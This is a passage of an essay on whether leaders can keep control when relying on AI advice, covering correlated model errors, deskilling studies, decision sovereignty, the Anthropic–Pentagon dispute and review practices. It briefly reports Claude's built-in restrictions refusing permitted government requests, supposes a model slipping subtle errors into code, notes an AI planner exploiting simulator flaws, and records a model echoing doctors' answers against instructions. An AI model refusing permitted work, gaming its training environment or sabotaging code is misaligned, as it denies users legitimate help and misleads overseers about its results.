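Forecasts of world events are closer to what a minister or general needs. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked now-outdated models from three companies about 568 events whose outcomes were known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. An event that surprised everyone counts as a shared error even if the models reasoned sensibly, so the correlation probably overstates how many flaws they share.

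Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two systems are wrong together. If each is wrong with probability *p* and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the answer is:

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

In one test, which read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. If two systems were each wrong 10 per cent of the time, that would reduce joint mistakes from about 4.2 to 3.3 per cent, still more than three times the 1 per cent expected if they were independent. In the tests themselves, pairs from different families both accepted 8.9 per cent of false claims, and pairs from the same family 9.8 per cent. A second method of reading the verdicts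 gave a slightly worse result for mixed pairs.

Tieman and Markou (2026) found in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* that five-model panels selected for how differently the models write gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than panels of similar ability.

All of these studies tested language models, mostly on short questions. A language model and a planner trained in a simulator might have less in common than two language models do, and Hill and Blair suggest using different algorithms or training data. But the Go tactic that Pelrine used also worked on Leela Zero, a program by another developer. Systems can also make the same mistake because they received the same wrong data. If three planning systems had used the record that listed the Minab school as a naval facility, they could all have recommended striking it.

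### When the machines disagree

The other half of the proposal has some support. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested whether a second model's disagreement helps identify wrong answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, disagreement scored 0.82 when the fairly capable Qwen-7B checked the smaller Llama-1B, and 0.61 when Llama-1B checked an even smaller model. This suggests that disagreement is a useful warning, especially when the checking model is more capable.

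It is less clear what people should do after the warning. Hill and Blair began with strategies that commanders can't judge, yet they propose that people judge those same strategies when the machines disagree. Sometimes this will be manageable. If two systems disagree only because one assumes that a bridge is standing, somebody can check the bridge. But if they disagree about how the enemy's government will react, the commander still can't judge the strategies, and she now has more plans to consider and less time to do it.

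Requiring AI systems to agree could also filter out the brilliant plans that made them worth consulting. Only one system in three might propose a move like Move 37. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. At least one answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. Strategies are even harder to compare than legal answers, because two completely different plans can both be good.

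### Why a proof is easier to trust

People can sometimes trust a machine's work long before they understand it. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

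Nobody had to read the 17 million lines to check the proof. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's main library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved that exact statement, and several separate checking programs accepted the proof. People were slower to understand it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft guide published on 22 November, still relied on 13 statements it didn't prove.

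The proof therefore shows that an explanation isn't always necessary. But nothing checks a strategy the way Lean checks a proof. Whether one step of a campaign leads to the next depends on the weather, the soldiers' morale and what the enemy decides to do, and no set of rules settles those in advance. Three planning systems that agree have therefore only produced the same judgment, without testing it against fixed rules as proof checkers do.

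Mathematicians also knew exactly what they wanted proved. A government would find it much harder to state its aims in a war precisely enough for a machine to check.

Computers can still check parts of a strategy, such as whether every truck has enough fuel to reach the next depot and whether any unit has to be in two places at once. These checks would catch some impossible plans, but they can't show that the depot will still be there when the trucks arrive.

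### Testing a strategy before it is too late

A commander may not need an explanation if she has other evidence that a plan will work. Rejecting every plan she couldn't explain would lose her battles she could have won. Suppose her staff's plan has a 60 per cent chance of success. The machine's plan has a 90 per cent chance if it rests on a correct assessment of the situation and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. She should prefer the machine's plan if she is more than about 57 per cent sure that the assessment is correct.

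That calculation treats all failures as equally bad. But the staff's plan might fail by forcing a retreat, and the machine's by losing the army. If losing the army is five times as bad, a 10 per cent chance of losing it is worse than a 40 per cent chance of having to retreat. She should then refuse the machine's plan, even if she is certain that the machine has judged correctly.

Her confidence in the machine could come partly from its track record. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it works, and they were right to, because so many patients had taken it. Few strategies have anything like that record. Even the flood minister's thirty good forecasts are weaker evidence than they seem, since a system that is wrong one time in 50 would get thirty in a row right more often than not. The minister would need about 300 correct forecasts in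 a row to be reasonably sure that the error rate was below 1 per cent, and a general never fights enough campaigns to test a system that way.

A good record on ordinary problems may also be weak evidence that a very unusual plan will work. It would help to track separately how the machine's recommendations turned out when the staff thought they were mistakes. If the machine was usually right when experienced officers thought it was wrong, a leader would have a good reason to listen to it the next time.

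Simulation can supply many more cases, but the results depend on the simulator's assumptions. An AI planner that learned its strategies in a simulator may have learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes, and testing it in the same simulator wouldn't reveal this. It would be better to test it in a different simulator, or against officers who play the enemy and try to defeat its plan. Wars are harder to simulate than floods because an enemy can deliberately do what the forecast didn't predict.

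The best check is often to try a small part of the plan. Hill and Blair compare disagreement between machines to artillery fire, where the first shells usually miss and an observer uses the misses to correct the aim. A small trial fits that comparison better, because it shows a real result, as a shell's landing does, while a second machine only produces another prediction. If a system recommended an odd sequence of sluice openings, the minister could open one sluice slightly for an hour and see whether the river fell by as much as the system predicted.

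Testing a plan on a small scale works only if the small version behaves like the full plan and people can undo it. Grant couldn't have sent a tenth of his army past Vicksburg as an experiment without giving the plan away. For a plan like his, the commander could ask the system to predict what should have happened by the third day, and decide in advance to turn back if it hasn't. That protection ends once turning back is impossible, so an unexplained plan that reaches that point early needs much better evidence.

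### Can people learn the machine's ideas?

Hill and Blair claim that original strategies are hard to understand immediately, which leaves open whether people could understand them later. Professional Go players seem to have learned a good deal from AI. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million of their moves from between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions improved after AlphaGo appeared, even where they chose a different move from the AI's, which suggests they weren't only memorising its moves. However, a Go program scored the decisions, so the study may partly measure how closely players' choices came to match the program's evaluations.

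In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach such ideas directly. They searched the internal workings of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, for concepts that didn't seem to appear in human games. Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

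| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but each percentage is based on only 12 or 16 puzzles, and the fourth player's gain was a single puzzle. The study had no comparison group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else.

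One of the puzzles shows what they were learning. AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could chase it away, planning to retreat it to a square it could have reached in the first place. Although this detour seems to waste a move, the pawn's advance weakens the black king's defences, which later makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen. The idea was not very hard to explain, though it was hard to find. The grandmaster put the bishop straight on the second square, but called the detour "clever" after seeing the analysis.

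AlphaZero's thinking may be less alien than Hill and Blair's title suggests. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that the program contains many human chess concepts, although it was trained without human games. But Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that they could teach to another AI, so their study can't show how many of AlphaZero's ideas people could not understand.

Officers who studied a planning system's strange ideas in peacetime might recognise some of them in a crisis and no longer have to follow them blindly. This would be harder for them than for the chess and Go players, who could test each idea in as many real games as they liked. Officers would have to rely mostly on exercises and simulations, and might learn some of the machine's mistakes along with its insights.

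## Could people and institutions still decide if the AI were withdrawn?

Officers who have learned some of a planning system's ideas could still use them if the system stopped working. Many other people who rely on AI would be worse off. They may have lost the ability to do the work themselves, and a power cut, a cyberattack or a supplier's decision could take away their access to the AI. The danger comes from losing both, since either loss can be harmless by itself. A ministry whose staff have forgotten how to forecast floods will manage as long as its forecasting system runs, and if the system fails, staff who still know how can make the forecasts themselves.

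### The operator kept for emergencies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how this can happen in chemical plants and other industrial processes. Engineers automate the routine work and keep a human operator for situations the machine can't handle. But the operator practised by doing the routine work. After years of watching a plant run itself, he has to take over when it is behaving strangely, which takes more skill than running it on a normal day. He also needs time to work out what is going on, because he hasn't been making the decisions that led up to it.

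The problem can stay hidden for a long time. Bainbridge pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually learned by running one by hand, but their successors would have no such experience. She concluded that automation, which employers often buy to save on skilled staff, can increase the need for training.

### Do doctors get worse?

*Ironies of Automation* presented an argument rather than experimental evidence. For AI in medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to spot growths. They counted only examinations done without AI. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before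 the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. That is about 60 fewer patients with an adenoma detected per thousand, with a plausible range of 16 to 105.

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall, such as later patients having fewer adenomas. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that takes years to build. If AI was responsible, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled.

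A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting effect. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
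| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did about as well after using AI as they had before. The experienced doctors' small decline could easily be due to chance, but the margin of error also includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

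Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. That would be reassuring for a hospital that gave up AI for good, but not for one whose system failed for an afternoon. Most of the Norwegian averages cover dozens or hundreds of examinations per doctor, so they couldn't show whether doctors did worse in the first few days.

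Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI didn't decline, but growing experience over that time could have hidden some loss of skill. The evidence for lasting deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore weak.

### Skills that people never learn

People who start out with AI may never acquire the skill. Barcaui, in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, randomly assigned 120 Brazilian business students to prepare a ten-minute presentation with ChatGPT or without any AI chatbot. In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group got 57.5 per cent of the answers right and the other group 68.5 per cent, a difference of about two questions out of 20.

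Only 85 of the students took the test, and nobody checked whether the comparison group had avoided AI. Each student had prepared one topic but the test covered every topic, so the scores also depended on what students had picked up elsewhere, such as from classmates' presentations. Because Barcaui compared scores only on day 45, the trial can't show whether the ChatGPT group forgot more or learned less to begin with, though an employer who needed them to know the material would have the same problem either way.

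Three randomised trials with 1,222 participants tested withdrawal more directly. Nachez's *Helped by GPT-5, Then Left to Their Own Devices* reports that people who had trained with GPT-5 succeeded 57 per cent of the time once it was removed, compared with 73 per cent for those who had trained without it. The GPT-5 group also gave up nearly twice as often. So part of what they lost may have been the willingness to keep trying, which could come back faster than a forgotten skill.

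### When a lost skill matters

Most sailors can't navigate by the stars, but GPS gives them a more accurate position than the stars gave earlier sailors. Losing a skill reduces people's control only if they need that skill to perceive what is happening, evaluate the options or act on a decision. Otherwise, they can let it go and spend the time on something else. Sharma and colleagues used a similar test in their study of Claude conversations.

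A skill that GPS replaced can also become relevant again, since a ship may need celestial navigation if an enemy jams its GPS signal. The US Naval Academy had stopped teaching the subject but brought it back in 2015, partly because of concern about attacks on GPS. Only some of a ship's crew need to know celestial navigation, and an institution can likewise keep an ability that most of its members lack.

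The test is harder to apply to evaluation. The flood minister doesn't need to calculate river levels, but somebody in her ministry has to notice when a forecast is absurd. It is less clear that this person must be able to produce forecasts. Restaurant critics can judge meals they couldn't cook, but they can taste the food. A hydrologist has to judge the forecast before the river rises, and he probably learned to do that by making forecasts himself.

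Some loss of a relevant skill may also be worth accepting. If doctors' unaided detection rate really does fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, but they reach 34.4 per cent with AI, patients as a group gain as long as the AI is available more than half the time. But if the AI adds nothing for experienced doctors, as in the Norwegian trial, there is no gain to offset even a small loss of skill.

This calculation works less well when the AI tends to fail when people most need it. The storm that raises the river can also cut off the ministry's power, and an enemy is more likely to jam GPS during a battle than during a training exercise.

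### Decision sovereignty

A state can also lose access if a supplier withdraws its model or restricts how customers may use it. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* defines *decision sovereignty* as a state's or military institution's authoritative control over six elements of a decision made with AI.

| Element | What the state controls |
|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions |
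| Routing | Which model, fallback or reviewer handles each task |
| Version | When to adopt, keep or replace a model, or go back to an earlier one |
| Constraint | What the system refuses to do, and when it passes a case to someone more senior |
| Audit | The records that let people review what happened |
| Action | Final approval |

Officers who approve every action may still not control which possible actions are brought to them. Suppose that a supplier's model refuses to analyse certain intercepted phone calls. The officers never see the targets or warnings that those calls would have revealed, so they have nothing to approve or reject. An update could have the same effect overnight, even if nobody at the supplier intended it. A supplier also gains bargaining power from being able to withdraw its model. Over time, staff may stop making requests that the model usually refuses.

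The paper's remedy is for the state to own the software that assigns tasks, applies the rules and keeps the records, and to treat each commercial model as a replaceable part. The test is whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

This is a sensible test, but the paper reports no experiments, and its two authors keep the details of their proprietary design secret. Replacing a model is also harder than replacing a battery, because two models can respond differently to the same instructions, and staff who have learned to spot one model's mistakes would have to learn another's.

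### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The paper's main example was a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that has since gone much further. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

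Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon wanted the law to be the only limit on its use of Claude. On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it.

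Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation for suppliers whose products could expose military systems to sabotage, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Either would have stopped Anthropic's terms from limiting the Pentagon, though the two threats seem to contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

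Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. The next day, the United States went to war with Iran using a targeting system with Claude built into it.

For some civilian agencies, the order was an unplanned test of what happens when AI is withdrawn. On 2 March the Department of Health and Human Services told its employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The National Nuclear Security Administration told teams to pause work that used Claude. The court's order doesn't state how much harm this did. An agency with a tested fallback wouldn't have had to start by finding out what depended on Claude.

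Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws and has so far won one case and lost the other. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. The government hadn't rebutted Anthropic's evidence that the company couldn't access, alter or shut down Claude once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. Lin also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

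On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under the other law, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and held that the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the risks.

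At the hearing in May, one of the judges in the majority called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That concern also applies to other developers' models. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. The label still bars the military and its contractors from using Claude.

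### A veto or a refusal?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. If an army has built its planning around one model, the supplier's terms limit what the army can do, even though voters didn't choose the supplier. Anthropic may know Claude's weaknesses better than anyone, but by Estlund's argument, this knowledge doesn't give it authority over the armed forces.

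Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, made the most worrying allegation. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. During an attack, that requirement would come close to giving the company a veto. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Michael was describing an offer to allow exceptions, and there was no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other restriction on operational decisions.

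The dispute can also be read as a supplier refusing to let its customer use a product however it chooses. A company that refuses to make a weapon isn't commanding the army that wanted to buy it. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it stop using Claude. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

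The appeals court's point about built-in restrictions complicates this, because training can make a model refuse even a task the contract allows. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A supplier can therefore restrict a customer unintentionally, even if it has no control over the model once it is running.

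Judged by the six elements, the Pentagon already had a good deal of decision sovereignty. It tested each new version of Claude before approving it, deployed copies didn't change by themselves, and Anthropic couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts. The Pentagon and Anthropic were fighting mainly over constraints.

A supplier's refusal works more like a veto when the customer can't easily go elsewhere. A customer with a good substitute loses some time and money, but a refusal can determine what a customer without one is able to do, even if the supplier wants no such power. The evidence on how easily Claude could be replaced is mixed. Hegseth said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, but he also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and allowed six months to replace it. In April, while the label was in dispute, government officials were discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model,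 Mythos.

A supplier's refusal can also protect the public. Like a clerk who won't carry out an abusive order, a company that won't help with mass surveillance makes it harder for a government to act alone. But a company mainly answers to its owners, and the next company might refuse for a worse reason or not refuse at all.

### AI developers that rely on their own models

Anthropic may depend on Claude more than most of its customers do, although no outside supplier can withdraw it. In an October 2026 securities filing reported by Infobae, the company said Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its code contributions in September. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic relied on ratings from its own models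 to make this estimate, which is a small example of the same dependence.

People may still be in control despite the 90 per cent figure. Programmers stopped writing most machine code decades ago, when compilers began producing it for them, but they still decided what their programs did. In Ru's terms, they handed over the execution but kept governing the activity. The comparison is imperfect because a compiler follows fixed rules, while Claude makes choices nobody specified. The 26 per cent figure matters more for control because leading a piece of research includes some of the governing.

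The amount of code could also make it hard for engineers to work without Claude. According to the same filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If that meant, for example, going from 100 lines a day to 4,500, an engineer who could carefully read 300 lines an hour would need 15 hours to read one day's code. If engineers therefore rely on AI to check and explain the code as well as write it, they might struggle to change it on their own.

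Anthropic might have to stop using Claude if it discovered a serious flaw, such as a tendency to put subtle errors into code. Its engineers would then have to search months of work for those errors without the tool they normally used. They could use an older model only if they had reason to think it didn't share the flaw.

### What a fallback would need

A fallback doesn't have to replace everything the AI did. Suppose the flood system forecasts river levels at 200 places every hour, and three hydrologists can each forecast four an hour by hand. If the system failed, the ministry could keep only 12 of those forecasts, but it could choose them beforehand, probably the ones for the dykes that protect the most people. If it used AI only to draft press releases, it might not need a fallback, since the releases could go out a day late.

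The hydrologists would also need gauge readings that didn't pass through the failed system, and enough practice without AI to turn those readings into forecasts. Somebody would need the authority to declare that the system could no longer be trusted. Making that decision could be harder than responding to a power cut, because a faulty system might keep producing plausible forecasts.

A contract with a second supplier would protect the ministry if it fell out with the first, but not if the flood cut its internet connection. A copy of the model on the ministry's own computers would keep working in both cases as long as the computers had power, though it would gradually become outdated. Neither would help much if the replacement had the same flaw that made the ministry stop trusting the original model.

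An AI developer that lost the use of a model it relied on would need engineers who understood the most important parts of its code well enough to repair them unaided, and records of the work the model had done. Even then, the engineers couldn't do research as fast as they had with the model. They would have to concentrate on finding the fault and keeping essential systems running while their rivals carried on at full speed.

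## Which practices keep leaders and institutions in charge?

A fallback is for days when an institution's AI is unavailable. On most days the AI works and is usually right, and the institution needs its people to use good advice without approving everything the system recommends.

Suppose a city's AI system recommends evacuating a low-lying district of 12,000 people by bus across the east bridge, with the district's 300 care home residents going last. In one version, the river will peak in three days. In the other, an embankment upstream has just given way, and the mayor has twenty minutes to choose a plan before it is too late to act.

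The plan contains a value judgement that is easy to miss. The system put the care homes last because it counts people moved per hour. A bus holds 50 people, but only eight if they are in wheelchairs, so the care homes would need 38 trips, which could instead move 1,900 other people.

### Making people think before they accept

A *cognitive forcing function* is a feature that interrupts people and makes them think before they can accept an answer. Doctors and pilots used checklists and compulsory pauses for this purpose before AI. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such features on 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong on a quarter of the questions. One design hid the advice until people asked for it, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and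 the third made them give their own answer before seeing it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once, with an explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the advice was wrong, although people still did much worse than those who had no AI. It made no real difference to overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people were correct about 67 per cent of the time with forcing and 72 per cent without it, so forcing may also have led them to reject some good advice.

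People found the forcing designs more complex. The more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong. A company that chooses its interface by asking users what they prefer could therefore reject the one that best protects them from wrong advice.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. On simple warnings, which would be easier to add, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial titled "'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail".

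Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied a problem closer to the mayor's. They gave 214 people plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their verdict, some people had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a key step changed, some did both and some did neither.

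People who looked for assumptions missed fewer errors than people who answered the what-if questions. But neither group differed reliably from people who were given no questions, so the abstract's claim that the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance" is too strong. In one of the paper's statistical models, the exercise appears to have made people less accurate. But in the same model, the faulty plans appear easier to judge than the sound ones, which is the opposite of the raw results. The researchers may have coded right and wrong backwards, in which case the model would be evidence that the exercise made people more accurate.

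In separate interviews with 12 people, the questions led some participants to look at steps they had skipped and return to the source material. This would help a mayor who has read only the summary. If the software requires her to name the most important assumption before she signs, she may write that the east bridge has to stay open, and an engineer can then check whether it will.

### Writing down one's own view first

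With three days to go, the mayor, the flood engineer and the head of social care can each read the gauge data and write down what they would do before they open the AI's recommendation. This guards against *anchoring*, people's tendency to shift their judgement towards a number or answer they have seen.

In an experiment reported in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people estimated quantities after seeing a misleading figure. Their estimates got about halfway from the figure to the truth if they saw the figure before the background information, and about two-thirds of the way if they saw it afterwards. This supports reading the evidence before the AI's answer, though the experiment didn't test whether writing down a view adds anything.

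In *From Tool to Teammate*, doctors who gave their own opinion before seeing the AI's scored about the same overall as doctors who saw the AI's opinion first, but about nine points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI was usually right and the researchers planted no errors in its advice, so being swayed by it probably helped.

That trial also revealed a problem with showing the AI your own answer first. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view. In a sample of cases where doctors had pasted in their answers, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time. When the model was given no answers, its list for the same case included all three of a doctor's diagnoses only 3 per cent of the time. The mayor should therefore keep her note to herself until the system has replied,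 or it may repeat her opinion and she may mistake that for confirmation.

Going first added about a minute and a half per case for the doctors who followed the instructions. The city could save time by consulting the AI only when its staff are unsure. This worked well in a simulation in *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025), although people still had to work through every case themselves first. The approach also depends on people knowing when they are likely to be wrong, and the ChatGPT users Fernandes and colleagues studied were bad at this.

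Even if the notes don't improve the decision, they are a useful record. If the mayor wrote that the care homes should go first and then signed a plan that put them last, her staff can ask what changed her mind. After a few years, the city can also see whether its staff or the system was usually right when the two disagreed.

### Asking for the plans that lost

An adviser can steer a decision by leaving things out, so the mayor should ask the system for several plans, the strongest case against each, and a list of the plans it discarded and why. The list might include moving care home residents upstairs instead of out of the district, which the system discarded because it counts everyone who stays as unprotected. The head of social care knows that some frail people could die during a move, and asks the mayor to reconsider that plan.

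A longer list of options doesn't necessarily make people think more independently. When Shi and colleagues showed raters three answers from one model, the raters became worse at the questions the model got wrong. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested advice from panels of three or five AI systems. People conformed most when the panel was unanimous, and even one dissenting opinion partly relieved the pressure to conform. The mayor therefore needs to see disagreement, not just more plans that share the same assumptions.

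Asking for the case against each plan takes little more than reading time, but a language model can object to any plan, so she learns very little from the fact that an objection exists. She should ask what evidence would make the second-best plan better than the first, and whether anyone can get that evidence before the buses leave.

### Giving someone the job of disagreeing

A city can also appoint a critic, either a person or an AI system, to argue against the plan that everyone seems to favour. This is meant to stop a group from settling on a plan because the mayor likes it or the system recommended it. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) includes a prompt for an AI critic, which has to identify the job applicant a group currently prefers, pick a strong rival and make the factual case for that rival in no more than 75 words.

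*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reports on an AI critic in groups where some members had less power than others. One junior member felt less isolated and said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But participants described the critic's effect on decisions as subtle, and another junior member thought it wasn't worth the energy if the outcome stayed the same. An AI critic may therefore be better at helping people speak up than at changing what the group decides.

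In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose a more ambitious practice called "scaffolded cognitive friction", in which AI agents present conflicting evidence and users have to write their own justifications. They would require it for high-stakes questions about values, and ban it where people wouldn't have time to intervene anyway. The idea is still only a proposal, and they offer three hypotheses for others to test, including that too much friction overwhelms people and makes them defer to the AI after all.

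A leader who has set the terms for relying on a forecast, as the flood minister did in April, can accept it with one click and still have effective control. Xu and colleagues therefore go too far when they treat one-click acceptance as a failure to defend cognitive sovereignty even when the answer is correct.

A human critic is most useful if she knows something the system doesn't. In Berger and colleagues' method, a second person decides when the first person and the AI disagree. Their formula for its accuracy assumes that all three make mistakes independently. If each is right 80 per cent of the time, the method is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If each person is right 70 per cent of the time and the AI 90 per cent, the method is right only 86.8 per cent of the time, worse than the AI alone. The city shouldn't ask an outsider to second-guess the river forecast just to have a critic. A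 retired bus manager who knows how many drivers will turn up at night could be much more useful.

### Practising without the system

The city could run a flood exercise four times a year with the AI switched off. This would keep skills in use and show which tasks nobody can do without the AI. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study, office workers and students gave up language models for four days. They found gaps in how they worked. Some felt awkward asking other people for help, and some had less motivation to understand texts or improve their writing.

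Four days is too short to show whether practice preserves a skill, and the participants weren't handling an emergency. The study is better evidence that exercises can reveal dependence than that they can cure it. Four one-day exercises a year for 30 staff would take 120 working days, about half of one full-time job. The city can use records of past floods, so that nobody is relying on the results while staff work more slowly.

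The exercise should also test the handover. If the team always knows in advance that the system will be off, it won't learn to notice when a running system starts giving bad advice.

### Giving reasons for saying yes

Institutions that ask for written reasons only when someone overrides the AI make it easier to accept its advice than to reject it. They could ask for a brief explanation either way, including what would have changed the person's mind. For example, a mayor who accepts an AI's bus plan might write, "I accepted the plan because the engineer confirmed that the bridge was open. I would have rejected it if the bridge had been closed." To write this, she would have to know what the plan depended on, and residents could challenge her reasoning later.

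The main argument for this practice is that it gives staff an incentive to check the AI's advice. Pay and feedback made Shaw and Nave's participants much better at rejecting faulty advice, so people check more carefully when they have a reason to. But writing a sentence is a weaker incentive, and staff could paste in the same one every time or ask the AI to write it.

Giving reasons also takes time. If an office handles 200 recommendations a day and each reason takes two minutes, it will spend almost seven hours a day giving reasons. Asking for reasons on a random one in 20 would take 20 minutes a day, and the office could still require them for every serious decision.

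### Planting errors to see who catches them

Airports test their security staff by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. A city could test the staff who review its AI advice in the same way, for example by listing a closed bridge as open during an exercise. This would show whether reviewers are checking the advice, which their signatures can't show.

In the mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, moderately experienced radiologists rated only 24.8 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong, much closer to the inexperienced group's score than to the very experienced group's. A hospital that judged its staff by years of service could easily have trusted the moderately experienced group too much. Training records can mislead too, as the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan showed.

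A few planted errors aren't enough to measure how well one reviewer catches mistakes. If a reviewer catches five out of ten, her true rate could plausibly be from 19 to 81 per cent. If she catches 50 out of 100, the range narrows to 40 to 60 per cent. A small city would have to combine results from several people or several years. It should also count how often reviewers reject correct advice, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

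Staff may resent being tricked by planted errors, or become more suspicious of the system than its real error rate justifies. Someone also has to remove each planted error before anyone acts on it, so planting them is safer in exercises than in real emergencies. And people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of.

### What only an institution can supply

A careful mayor can write down her own view, but she can't give herself two more days or hire an independent engineer during a flood. The institution has to arrange for the extra time and the engineer beforehand.

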